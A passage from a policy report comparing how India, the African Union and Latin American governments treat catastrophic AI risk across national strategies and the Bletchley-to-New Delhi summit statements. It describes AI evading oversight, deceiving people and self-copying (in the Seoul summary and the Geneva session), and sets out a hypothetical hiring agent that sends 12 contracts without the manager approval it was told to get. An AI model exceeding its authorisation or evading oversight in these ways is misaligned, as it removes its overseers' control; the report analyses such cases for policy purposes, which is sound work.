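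India's earlier financial-sector rules address some of the risk. The central bank's 2016 cybersecurity framework required banks to monitor their systems continuously, report incidents and plan for recovery. In 2025, a committee the bank had set up recommended adding attacks on AI models to banks' cybersecurity procedures and creating a tiered system for reporting AI failures. SEBI, the securities regulator, requires market institutions to run security operation centres and check for vulnerabilities. These rules also help against AI-assisted attackers, although India wrote most of them for attackers who work at human speed.

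The government's other measures included the AI Governance and Economic Group, CERT-In's auditing guidelines and the planned emergency powers over AI services. The emergency powers could be the broadest of these, because an order to suspend a service could apply whether people were using it to attack banks or to plan a biological weapon. However, suspending a service would not remove instructions that an attacker had already received from it.

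Kulkarni wants India to go further and build institutions that can evaluate frontier models and decide when they are safe enough for Indian conditions. She also asks whether access to these models should depend on government oversight and, where necessary, licences. The drafting committee advised against licences but left room for exceptions, and a model that can break into payment systems would be a strong candidate. Her argument is about cyberattacks, but an institution able to test models for hacking skills could later hire biologists and test for other dangers.

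### The disinformation specialists of Santo Domingo

In June 2026, the Latin American and Caribbean delegations at Santo Domingo agreed to set up a regional group of disinformation specialists and write a rapid-response playbook. The 2024 Montevideo roadmap had already included a disinformation subgroup, the only one of its 11 products aimed at deliberate misuse of AI. The roadmap also lists digital security as a challenge, but no product deals with it.

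By choosing this form, the governments accepted that AI misuse can cross borders quickly and that officials should know in advance who to call. The same reasoning applies to an attack on a shared power grid or an engineered outbreak, and a region able to keep a list of disinformation experts could also keep one of grid engineers and virologists.

The playbook could even be a first step towards preparing for real attacks. If a video appeared to show a chemical attack in a Caribbean port, disinformation specialists could judge whether the video was fake, but only someone with access to the port and a laboratory could rule out a real attack accompanied by a fake video. To practise such a case, the specialists would need contacts in health ministries and civil protection agencies, and those contacts would also be useful in a real attack.

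Including disinformation also leaves less space for other subjects, because each roadmap has room for only a few products. Governments find it hard to agree on disinformation, since one may consider something disinformation that another sees as legitimate criticism. Agreement on biological weapons should be easier, because almost every country has joined a treaty that bans them.

### Why disinformation gets the most attention

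Elections are part of the reason these strategies pay more attention to disinformation than to engineered pandemics. India, Mexico and South Africa all held national elections in 2024, which gave politicians reason to worry about fake videos of themselves. The African Union's strategy, completed that summer, lists election manipulation among the main risks of AI. Ministers are much more likely to face a fake video than an engineered pandemic before the next election, although the pandemic would be far worse for them.

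There is more evidence about deepfakes than about AI-assisted weapons development, which matters because India's committee wanted its risk framework to reflect real-world evidence of harm. A voter can save a deepfake and send it to a journalist, but evidence about weapons is harder to collect and share. Research on AI and weapons is limited, and some of it could itself cause harm, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Publishing a study of how well AI helps with weapons development may also break national security laws or treaties.

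A lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence of how large the danger is. The same report finds that AI "can lower existing expertise barriers" by combining scattered information and tailoring advice, but expertise is only one of several obstacles. A minister could reasonably believe that an AI-assisted biological attack is unlikely in any given year, but the harm would be so great that even a small probability could justify some preparation.

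Existing organisations are probably the main explanation, as they seem to be for Kenya's cyber task force. UNESCO already ran media literacy programmes and was helping the African Union write a regional framework on media literacy when the Union adopted its strategy. UNESCO also supports the Latin American working group. India already had laws on impersonation and rules for online platforms.

Elections cannot explain why the African Union and India include measures against cyberattacks, because cyberattacks are less visible to voters than deepfakes. The African Union and India both had cybersecurity agreements or agencies to build on.

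This explanation is incomplete, because there are also organisations that deal with disease. The Guidelines even mention India's medical research council, which wrote ethical rules for AI in biomedical research and health care. Those rules cover patient safety, bias and responsibility for mistakes. An organisation seems to bring a risk into an AI text only if it already connects that risk with computers, and few health agencies had reason to connect pathogens with computers before 2023.

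### Whether weapons belong in a separate policy

Defenders of these texts can argue that an AI strategy is the wrong place to address biological weapons. Making such a weapon is already a crime. The UK Government identified obstacles such as getting materials and equipment, and biosecurity officials can control access to these, for instance by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. These controls work whether an attacker learned the method from a chatbot, a textbook or a former colleague. A short AI strategy would also be poor if it tried to cover every crime.

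The argument works well for cyberattacks. The African Union's strategy refers readers to national cybersecurity strategies, and India's committee names the responsible agencies and describes what they require. A reader can follow these references to the policy on attacks against a power grid.

The strategies do not mention any biosecurity law, treaty or health agency role in responding to AI-assisted attacks with biological or chemical weapons. This omission does not reflect a general decision to leave out security matters, since the African Union and Indian strategies both include autonomous weapons, which have at least as strong a claim to a separate policy.

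Biosecurity officials also need AI policy to get them developers' test results. They can inspect a laboratory or restrict the sale of a toxin, but they cannot see whether a new model has started to give useful advice on growing a pathogen. A developer that has run the tests will know. One sentence in an AI strategy could direct the national AI body to obtain developers' biological and chemical test results and share them with people in the health and defence ministries who understand them.

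## What the same governments signed at international meetings

India and a few African and Latin American governments joined statements at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 that describe mass harm from AI more plainly than their own strategies do. Many of the same governments joined three later statements, in Paris, Rio de Janeiro and New Delhi, the last of which no longer uses the word "risk".

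### From "catastrophic harm" to no mention of risk

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the countries agreed that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said this harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to address them, including safety tests and more expertise within government. They also said that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

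Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) used "severe" instead of "catastrophic", but described the danger more precisely. Its first example was a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons. Its second was a model that evades human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission, which amounts to loss of control, although the statement doesn't use that term. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

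The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Paris, 2025) lists access to AI, open models, jobs, energy use and international cooperation as priorities. The signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but did not mention thresholds. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation. India, Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were among the founders of a platform to support AI projects in the public interest.

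The leaders of BRICS, a group of 11 large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio in July 2025. They wanted countries to address "both immediate and long-term risks" and humans to keep ultimate authority over AI. However, their examples of misuse were fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation, with no mention of biological or chemical weapons.

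Among the signatories of the five statements, only BRICS leaders discussed artificial general intelligence. They called for a "prudent approach" and warned that a few actors could own the technology, which would worsen inequality and make other countries dependent on them. They did not discuss the possibility that nobody would control it. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, similarly said as host that AI "must not be a privilege for the few" (quoted in D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

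The declaration of India's AI Impact Summit (2026) does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". One sentence resembles the Bletchley text, in which the governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of frontier risks. In New Delhi, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

The table applies the four questions to each statement, for catastrophic risk only.

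| Statement | Named? | Explained? | Measure? | Body responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes, as catastrophic harm | Briefly, as misuse or control problems | Research, safety tests and national policies | Governments in general |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes, as severe risks | Yes, with weapons and evasion of oversight | Thresholds, testing and national frameworks | AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions" |
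| Paris, February 2025 | No | No | None | None |
| BRICS, July 2025 | Only as "long-term risks" | No | None specific to it | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No | No | None | None |

The statements these governments signed were most specific about AI risk in Seoul, although they had already dropped the word "catastrophic" by then. The language on risk later weakened, even though several developers were adding safeguards against biological misuse in 2025.

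### What India put first as host

India organised the declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars. The first is about making AI resources affordable and available to every country, the second is about economic growth and social good, and the third is "Secure and Trusted AI". The other four cover science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency.

The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its section on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, and introduces the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. Governments could add tests for dangerous abilities to this collection, but the declaration does not call for this.

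The signatories did not remove any wording about catastrophic risk at the last minute, although the summit's organisers released the declaration late on a Saturday, a day later than expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that the Council's secretariat circulated on 10 February, already has the final security passage word for word, and the rest of the text barely changed afterwards. The draft was itself a revision, so an earlier version may have mentioned risks.

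India won broad support in New Delhi, where the United States, Britain and China all signed and the total reached 91 countries and organisations within days. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that neither the United States nor Britain signed in Paris.

India's own priorities explain why it dropped the subject of risk at least as well as a wish to win those signatures does. India had also put innovation first in its Guidelines, published three months earlier. The wish to win signatures does not fit the British case well. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that a British government spokesperson had complained that the Paris statement had too little on global governance. The New Delhi declaration has even less.

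### Who signed

The table includes every African, Latin American or Caribbean government on the lists of signatories. "Partner" means that a country endorsed the BRICS statement without being a full member.

| Government | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | BRICS | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya, Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
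| South Africa | No | No | Lists differ | Yes | No |
| Egypt | No | No | Lists differ | Yes | Yes |
| Ethiopia | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Morocco, Senegal | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Djibouti | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Côte d'Ivoire | No | No | Lists differ | No | No |
| Botswana, Gambia, Mauritius, Mozambique, Seychelles, Tanzania | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | No | No |
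| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mexico | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uruguay | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Colombia | No | No | Lists differ | No | No |
| Bolivia, Cuba | No | No | No | Partner | Yes |
| Costa Rica, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi columns are based on copies of the texts on government websites. The British page is headed "countries represented", so "yes" in the Bletchley column means that a country attended and joined the declaration.

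The Paris column is less reliable. The copy of the statement on dig.watch lists Estonia twice, so it names only 57 countries, one fewer than The Brussels Times counted. The dig.watch copy includes South Africa but not Egypt, Colombia or Côte d'Ivoire, and other lists differ on these four.

D'Auria (2025), in *Following historic agreements reached during the 17th Summit*, names Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba as the partner countries that endorsed the BRICS AI statement. Nigeria and Uganda are also partners, according to BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), but D'Auria doesn't mention them.

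Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi declaration after the summit, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list of participants on an Indian embassy's website does not include them.

National leaders also adopted a separate declaration in Seoul. Ten countries and the European Union signed it, but not India or any African or Latin American country, according to an Australian government copy of the AI Seoul Summit documents (2024). These governments joined only the ministers' statement the next day.

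India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico are the only governments in the table that joined either of the statements naming a catastrophic or severe risk. The African Union Commission and the Union's other 52 member states joined neither. For most countries in this report, then, leaving these risks out of their national AI strategies does not contradict what they signed internationally.

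### The UN dialogue in Geneva

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

allAfrica's *AI Explained* (2026), a reposted UN News article, lists loss of control among the main risks the panel identified, alongside online abuse, disinformation, crime, harm to mental health and environmental damage. It describes loss of control mildly, as AI becoming harder to monitor and govern as it grows more autonomous. The panel also found that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Developing countries often depend on systems they cannot inspect, and companies carry out many of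 the safety assessments of their own products.

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments want reliable evidence before they regulate, but by the time they have enough, the technology may have changed. India faces this problem because it prefers a risk framework based on real-world harm.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, used the language of Bletchley when he told UN News that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause "catastrophic harm", either on its own or through malicious users. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador and co-chair of the Dialogue, talked about the "AI divide" between countries with strong infrastructure and those still struggling to get connected. Both interviews appear in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026).

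*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) describes a similar split in the safety session. Orembo works for the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. Scientists warned that frontier models had shown they could deceive people. Most governments from the Global South argued about power and capacity instead. A South African delegate demanded rules that reflect the realities of developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few countries own the AI infrastructure, they also hold most of the evidence about its risks. Orembo reports no statement by India.

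The Costa Rican minister's point applies to catastrophic risk as much as to bias. A government without the computers or experts to test a frontier model cannot check a developer's claim that the model will not help make a weapon or escape its operators' control. But neither she nor the South African delegate is reported to have made that connection. Orembo thinks concerns about weapons and loss of control are legitimate, but argues that international safety work overlooks the harms that ordinary AI systems already do in Africa. A later section covers this dispute over what safety means.

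Latin America also had a position paper for the meeting, Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), but governments did not write it. It came out of the civil society consultation around the Santo Domingo summit. Paola Galvez Callirgos of Globethics coordinated and edited the contributions, and the final version lists 18 endorsing organisations, including Chile's national AI centre, CENIA.

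The contributors prioritize harms that have already occurred, "without neglecting the emerging risks of frontier models and agentic systems". They recommend accountability rules suited to such systems and to "dual-use risks", but do not explain what those risks are. Elsewhere, the paper treats frontier developers mainly as companies that should report which languages their models cover and help pay for regional infrastructure and language data.

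Several of the other proposals would help against catastrophic risk. The contributors want a binding international agreement with a monitoring body, and regional testing laboratories that cooperate with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They also propose seven "red lines", the first of which is a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The other six concern surveillance, profiling and unfair automated decisions, and none of them would prohibit a model that helps make biological weapons.

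Even so, the contributors named frontier risk in a short passage and attached recommendations to it. The region's ministers had not done this in their published declarations. Both groups met in Santo Domingo in the same week of June 2026, so a general lack of interest across the region does not explain the ministers' silence.

### Why a government might sign abroad what it leaves out at home

Some of the seven governments that joined the Bletchley or Seoul statements wrote their domestic texts first, so differences between those texts and the statements are not contradictions. Rwanda approved its policy half a year before Bletchley, and Chile's government dated its AI bill 15 days before the Seoul statement. The inconsistency is clearer for Kenya and Nigeria, which published their strategies ten and sixteen months after Seoul. Neither strategy lists loss of control among its main risks. India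 named loss of control in its Guidelines but left out biological and chemical weapons.

Whether a government joined the Seoul statement is a poor guide to what it wrote in its domestic AI policies and bills. Brazil did not join, but its Senate later approved a bill that would require some developers to document safety tests before release.

#### Different ministries

A foreign ministry might agree to wording at a summit that the technology ministry never sees. Kenya is a partial example, since its technology ministry's strategy doesn't mention the network of AI safety institutes that the country's technology envoy had joined.

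India is an exception. Its IT ministry released the Guidelines, and Abhishek Singh, an official from the same ministry, co-chaired the Paris summit's working group on AI governance. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that the group brought together 29 states and met for seven months. The IT ministry's Digital India website also announced new signatories to the New Delhi declaration. Indian officials knew the international debate well while the drafting committee was working.

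If this explanation is right, contact between the two groups should also lead to domestic texts that address frontier risk. Kenya's forthcoming policy will be a useful test because Orembo is helping to write it.

#### A cheap courtesy

None of the five statements has a penalty, so a government could sign to please the host or to secure a place at the next meeting. India, Kenya, Rwanda and Chile joined the Bletchley and Seoul statements, which name an extreme danger, and also the Paris and New Delhi statements, which do not. All four governments are unlikely to have changed their minds about the danger at the same time, so they probably accepted whatever each host and the largest countries had agreed on.

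However, the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, and Cuba entered a reservation at Cartagena. A government that strongly disagreed with the Seoul clause on weapons could also have stayed away or entered a reservation.

All seven governments also nominated an expert to the panel that commented on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Kenya took part in joint tests of AI models. Testing takes more staff and time than nominating an expert, so Kenya's signature was more than a courtesy, even if it had little effect on the national strategy.

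#### A danger that only international action can control

On this view, governments can reasonably leave catastrophic risk to summits because the developers are abroad. The Bletchley signatories wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", and the African Union's only clause on existential risk assigns the subject to diplomats. The panel's finding that two countries together have about 90% of computing power also supports this view.

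But the same governments also promised to act at home. At Bletchley they resolved to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries". In Seoul, ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks for frontier models that are commercially or publicly available "in our respective jurisdictions". That includes a model that a California company sells to customers in Lagos or Santiago. A government that acted on this statement would have had to mention such models in its own policy.

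If this explanation is right, the governments should also raise catastrophic risk where they have the most international influence. Brazil and India had that chance at the Rio and New Delhi summits, but neither summit produced a clause on weapons or loss of control. African governments have another opportunity in the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July 2026. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chairs it, and its members include the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo (Munga, 2026, *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*). Its stated mission is to find ways to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability, which allows work on catastrophic risk but doesn't require it.

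The explanation that governments signed out of courtesy fits the published statements best, though it does not account for Kenya's participation in tests. Negotiating records would be better evidence. If they showed that India or Nigeria had asked for the clause on biological weapons in Seoul, courtesy would not explain why their own texts omit it. If they showed that the two governments had accepted the British and South Korean hosts' draft without comment, the signatures would indicate only that neither had a strong objection.

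## How "responsible", "trustworthy" and "secure" came to stand for "safe"

Governments wrote about AI safety at Bletchley Park, but in New Delhi they preferred "Secure and Trusted AI". The African Union and India use "safe" in their own texts, but usually beside "responsible", "trusted" or "secure", as if the words were interchangeable. A secure system keeps attackers out, and a trusted system is one that people are willing to rely on, whether or not they should. A system can be both and still be unsafe. For example, a bank's AI system could be highly secure and fully trusted by customers but still make a ruinous trade that nobody ordered.

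*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) associates safety with accidents and security with attacks. Safety is a system's ability to "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes" when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain. It matters even if nobody is trying to make the system fail.

### Safety in the UNESCO and OECD texts

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines safety risks very broadly as "unwanted harms", and security risks as "vulnerabilities to attack". Unwanted harms include everything from a wrong diagnosis to a worldwide disaster, so the definition covers catastrophic risk without naming it. The only method the Recommendation adds is privacy-protecting access to good data for training and checking models. That would help with a diagnostic tool that has learned from too few African patients, but not with an AI agent that ignores its instructions.

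UNESCO covers control under other principles. It says people may "cede control in limited contexts", but the decision to do so remains theirs. A person should also have the final say when a decision is hard to reverse or a matter of life and death.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has a principle on "robustness, security and safety", under which AI systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable risks. In 2024, governments added that if systems risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour", people should be able to override, repair or decommission them safely.

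### Three changes of meaning

The African Union's strategy treats safety as information security. It calls AI systems safe and secure if "non-authorised and maleficent actors cannot access them", no data breaches occur, and staff quickly find and contain any security breach. UNESCO would classify all three conditions as security. The same section discusses accidental harm from AI, such as faulty predictions of conflict, but the definition leaves this out, so a law that copied it would cover only cybersecurity.

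In other passages, safety is one item in a list. The last of the seven principles in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* is "Safety, Resilience & Sustainability". Under it, the guidelines call for safeguards against harm and for systems that detect anomalies and give early warnings. The same paragraph encourages small, resource-efficient models. UNESCO's list has ten principles and the OECD's has five. With a list like this, a ministry could report progress on nine of ten principles even if nobody had tested a model for dangerous abilities.

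UNESCO and the OECD partly guard against calling a system trustworthy when it is fair and private but unsafe. The OECD wants governments to consider its principles as a whole, and UNESCO describes trustworthiness as the outcome of putting all of its principles into practice. The African Union uses "responsible" more narrowly. It asks member states to embrace "a responsible AI concept", and its list of what they should avoid covers bias, wider inequalities, marginalisation, loss of culture and identity, and technological gaps, but not accidents.

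The third change is in the reason for wanting safety. India's first principle is trust, because "without trust, innovation and adoption will stagnate". The OECD had already linked trust to adoption in 2018, when it planned an expert group to find principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI".

Developers have a reason to make AI safe if they want it adopted, since a hospital won't buy a diagnostic tool that its doctors distrust. But users can only react to failures they know about. A chatbot that occasionally gives accurate advice on growing a pathogen could stay popular for years, so a company that cared only about adoption would have little reason to fix it before a disaster. India's committee says trust also supports risk mitigation. UNESCO sets a stricter standard by saying that people should have "good reason to trust" AI.

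### A hiring agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose a logistics company tells an AI agent to fill 40 warehouse jobs by Friday. Auditors find no bias, the agent explains every ranking, it keeps applicants' data private, and no outsider has broken into it. The company has instructed the agent to get a manager's approval for each contract. On Thursday the agent is still 12 workers short, so it uses its own valid login to send 12 contracts without asking anyone.

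| Text | Deciding words | Is the agent unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, on safety | "unwanted harms" | Yes, if the contracts harm or could harm somebody |
| OECD, on safety | "function appropriately", "undesired behaviour" | Yes, even if nobody comes to harm |
| African Union, on safe and secure systems | "non-authorised and maleficent actors cannot access them" | No |
| India, seventh principle | "minimise risks of harm", "detect anomalies" | Probably, if no safeguard caught the contracts |
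| India, on loss of control | "remain within defined bounds" | Yes |
| India, on "AI safety tools" | "bias mitigation, fairness testing, and explainability" | No |

The OECD's wording gives the clearest answer, because behaviour can be undesired before it does any damage. But the clause on undesired behaviour calls only for a way to stop the system. A company that could switch the agent off would comply, even though the agent would still not be functioning appropriately.

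Under UNESCO's definition, the answer depends on whether there was harm. If all 12 people turn out to be good workers the company needed, harm is hard to find. The company could still cite UNESCO's principle on human oversight, because nobody had given the agent the decision.

The African Union's definition is about unauthorised actors who gain access to an AI system. In this case the agent is the system, so it doesn't count as an unauthorised actor. Under the criteria from India's committee, the agent would pass every test in the areas listed for "AI safety tools" but fail the standard in the subsection on loss of control.

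Twelve unapproved contracts are a small problem, but an agent that exceeded its instructions in the same way while managing a power grid could cause a national blackout, which the African Union's definition would not cover either.

### How the words travelled

UNESCO gave the African Union technical support. The African Union cites UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment as good practice for measuring the effects of AI systems, and uses its materials on media literacy and training for judges. UNESCO's vocabulary also reaches Latin American governments through its readiness assessments. But UNESCO's influence can't explain why the African Union reduced safety to security, because UNESCO distinguishes between the two.

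Funders and consultants may have spread the broader words. Contributors to the African Union's strategy include a representative of the African Development Bank and three people listed without an institution, and development agencies supported the Rwandan and Kenyan texts. A funder has reason to prefer "responsible AI", since one project with that title can pay for a data protection office, a bias toolkit and a training course. The acknowledgements do not show who chose the African Union's wording, so this explanation is a guess.

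The spread of the OECD's vocabulary is easier to trace. In June 2019, leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text. India's committee later used the OECD's definition of an AI system word for word in its glossary. According to the OECD, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations also use that definition.

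Global Trade Alert, a service that monitors trade policy, found that governments implement the OECD's safety principle through different requirements, including data security, licensing, prohibitions and testing. Two countries could therefore both claim to follow the principle while one protects databases and the other tests models.

India's emphasis on trust also comes partly from finance. The committee adapted its seven principles from a framework for "Responsible and Ethical Enablement" of AI that a Reserve Bank of India committee published in August 2025. Banks depend on trust more than most businesses because worried customers can withdraw their money. Trust is a weaker guide for a model still in training, because it has no customers yet.

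### "Seguridad" and "segurança"

Portuguese *segurança*, like Spanish *seguridad*, can mean either "safety" or "security". Drafters who want to keep UNESCO's distinction have to add a second word, such as *protección*, or explain what they mean. The ministers at Cartagena did neither when they wrote "ética, segura y responsable". This could be translated as "ethical, safe and responsible" or "ethical, secure and responsible", and the list of adjectives alone doesn't show which is meant.

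In an annexure, India's committee summarises Brazil's AI bill as a proposal for "secure, reliable AI systems". The Portuguese was probably *seguros e confiáveis*, which could equally mean "safe and trustworthy". An Indian official who read only the summary might think the bill was a cybersecurity measure, although it would also require some developers to document safety tests.

The OECD publishes official versions of its Recommendation only in English and French. Anyone who translates it into another language must label the translation unofficial and warn that its accuracy "cannot be guaranteed". A Spanish-speaking drafter therefore depends on an unofficial translator to keep "security" and "safety" apart. The African Union's drafters had both English words and used them together, so translation does not explain their definition.

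### Two research communities

The vocabularies also come from two groups of researchers who seldom work together. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics both took shape from the mid-2010s. AI safety started with system safety and aligning AI with people's goals. AI ethics formed around principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability, with particular attention to the communities that AI affects. Governments looking for principles would have found a ready-made list in the ethics literature.

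*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They used a language model to score how much each paper discussed the other field and how much it combined ideas from both. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 59 papers as "critical bridging", which means addressing the disagreements between the fields while looking for problems to solve together.

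The 95.4% figure does not show that the two groups are hostile, because a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. A specialist in medical privacy, for example, may have no reason to discuss runaway AI agents. Only 32 papers counted as "radical confrontation", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found concerns shared by both fields, including transparency and weak governance. But a government that takes advice from only one field will probably hear only that field's terms.

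### Whether the broad terms hide catastrophic risk

Critics of the broad terms argue that governments can use them to claim progress on safety without doing anything about catastrophic risk. India's list of "AI safety tools" is a good example. The country's AI Safety Institute could promote excellent tools for bias, fairness and explainability, and describe this work as AI safety in its annual report, without ever testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

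Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of a similar problem they call "superficial co-optation", in which people mention the other field's concerns as cover, without changing their own methods or priorities. Either field can do this, so a frontier developer might also talk about fairness to make a narrow safety programme look more complete.

Defenders reply that the broad terms are accurate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. They object to reserving the term for catastrophes caused by future systems, because they want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. Their view also accounts for the reverse of the hiring agent case. Under a definition based only on obedience, a lending program that followed its instructions perfectly but rejected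 every applicant from one poor district would count as safe.

A ministry can cite Harding and Kirk-Giannini to call its work on bias "safety", but not to justify leaving out catastrophic risk. Their definition explicitly includes large-scale terrorism and harms from autonomous AI, and they want researchers on both kinds of harm to take part in political discussions.

They also distinguish between the concept people believe they are using and the one that guides what they do. They say many safety researchers accept a broad definition but in practice concentrate on catastrophes. India's institute could have the opposite problem if its broad mission shrinks in practice to fairness and explanation.

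Politically, the defenders argue that broad terms attract support. Both the United States and China signed the New Delhi declaration, for example. A finance minister who would not pay to prevent a disaster that has never happened might pay for a laboratory that checks hospital software, and that laboratory could later test frontier models.

They can also point to the OECD as evidence that governments can add stronger language later. Its members added the clause on undesired behaviour to an existing safety principle, without having to negotiate a new treaty. But this took five years, and some texts are harder to extend than others. UNESCO's phrase "unwanted harms" already covers loss of control, whereas the African Union would have to rewrite its definition. The African Union's 2027 review is meant to refine indicators and improve implementation, so it would not obviously include a new definition.

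India's Guidelines use both vocabularies, so they are a useful test of the defenders' argument. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry wrote in the foreword that the framework should support "evolving conceptions of safety and trust". The committee put trust first but also wrote a subsection on loss of control, so the broad terms did not prevent it from naming the danger.

The committee gave loss of control its own name and category rather than relying on "safe and trusted" to cover it, but the risk then disappeared from the practical plans. The action plan includes "Safe and Trusted tools", with bias mitigation, privacy-enhancing tools and deepfake detection as examples. The glossary has 28 entries, including fairness, explainability and transparency, but none for safety, trust or loss of control. India's experience therefore supports the claim that broad terms leave room for catastrophic risk,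 but not the hope that officials will address that risk without specific instructions. If the glossary had defined safety partly as staying "within defined bounds", the committee's own phrase, the institute would have had a reason to test for agents like the one in the warehouse.

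## The case for putting capacity and present harms first

A government that writes more about inclusion than about loss of control may have good reasons. It may believe that a state with little money should start with the harms its citizens already suffer and with its own shortage of skills, data and computing power. The argument has five steps:

1. Governments have little money and attention to spare.
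2. AI systems already harm people through exclusion, surveillance and bias.
3. Foreign companies build the frontier models, beyond the reach of local law.
4. Missing out on AI would itself be a grave loss.
5. National strategies should therefore put capacity-building and present harms first.

Even critics of this argument's conclusion accept its first step. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) write in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that poverty, armed conflict and weak institutions consume much of these countries' focus and resources. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman quoted in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, goes further and says Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity.

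Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa and Chinasa Okolo both accept the second step of this argument. Okolo said at a webinar run by the American think tank Brookings (2025) that AI safety narratives often put technical risk ahead of "broader societal harms".

Evidence from all three places supports the third step. According to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*, Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, and most of South Asia and Latin America depends on outside infrastructure. In India, the founder Chetan Mangalwedhe opposed a general AI law partly because the country mostly uses models built by others.

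Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, says that failing to invest in AI would mean "a definite economic setback" and more dependence on the United States and China. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, made a similar point in 2026, saying, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

India's drafting committee came close to the fifth step when it told regulators to prioritize "real and present harm", although it also included threats to life. But people can accept several of the steps and still reject the conclusion. Okolo, for example, later co-wrote two papers about severe AI risks in Africa.

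### Orembo's distinction between model risk and deployment risk

Model risk comes from what an AI system can do, while deployment risk comes from how institutions use it. Orembo gives four examples of deployment risk: a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse, automated welfare decisions that people cannot appeal, and a medical translation tool that fails in a language it was not tested in.

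She concludes that a model can "pass every frontier safety evaluation and still produce unsafe outcomes" elsewhere. For example, a model might refuse to help with weapons, never deceive its testers and never try to escape, and so pass its tests because nobody had tested it in the language a rural clinic needs. When the clinic uses it to translate a prescription, it could turn "antibiotic" into "insecticide", a mistake that the UN's scientific panel on AI has reported.

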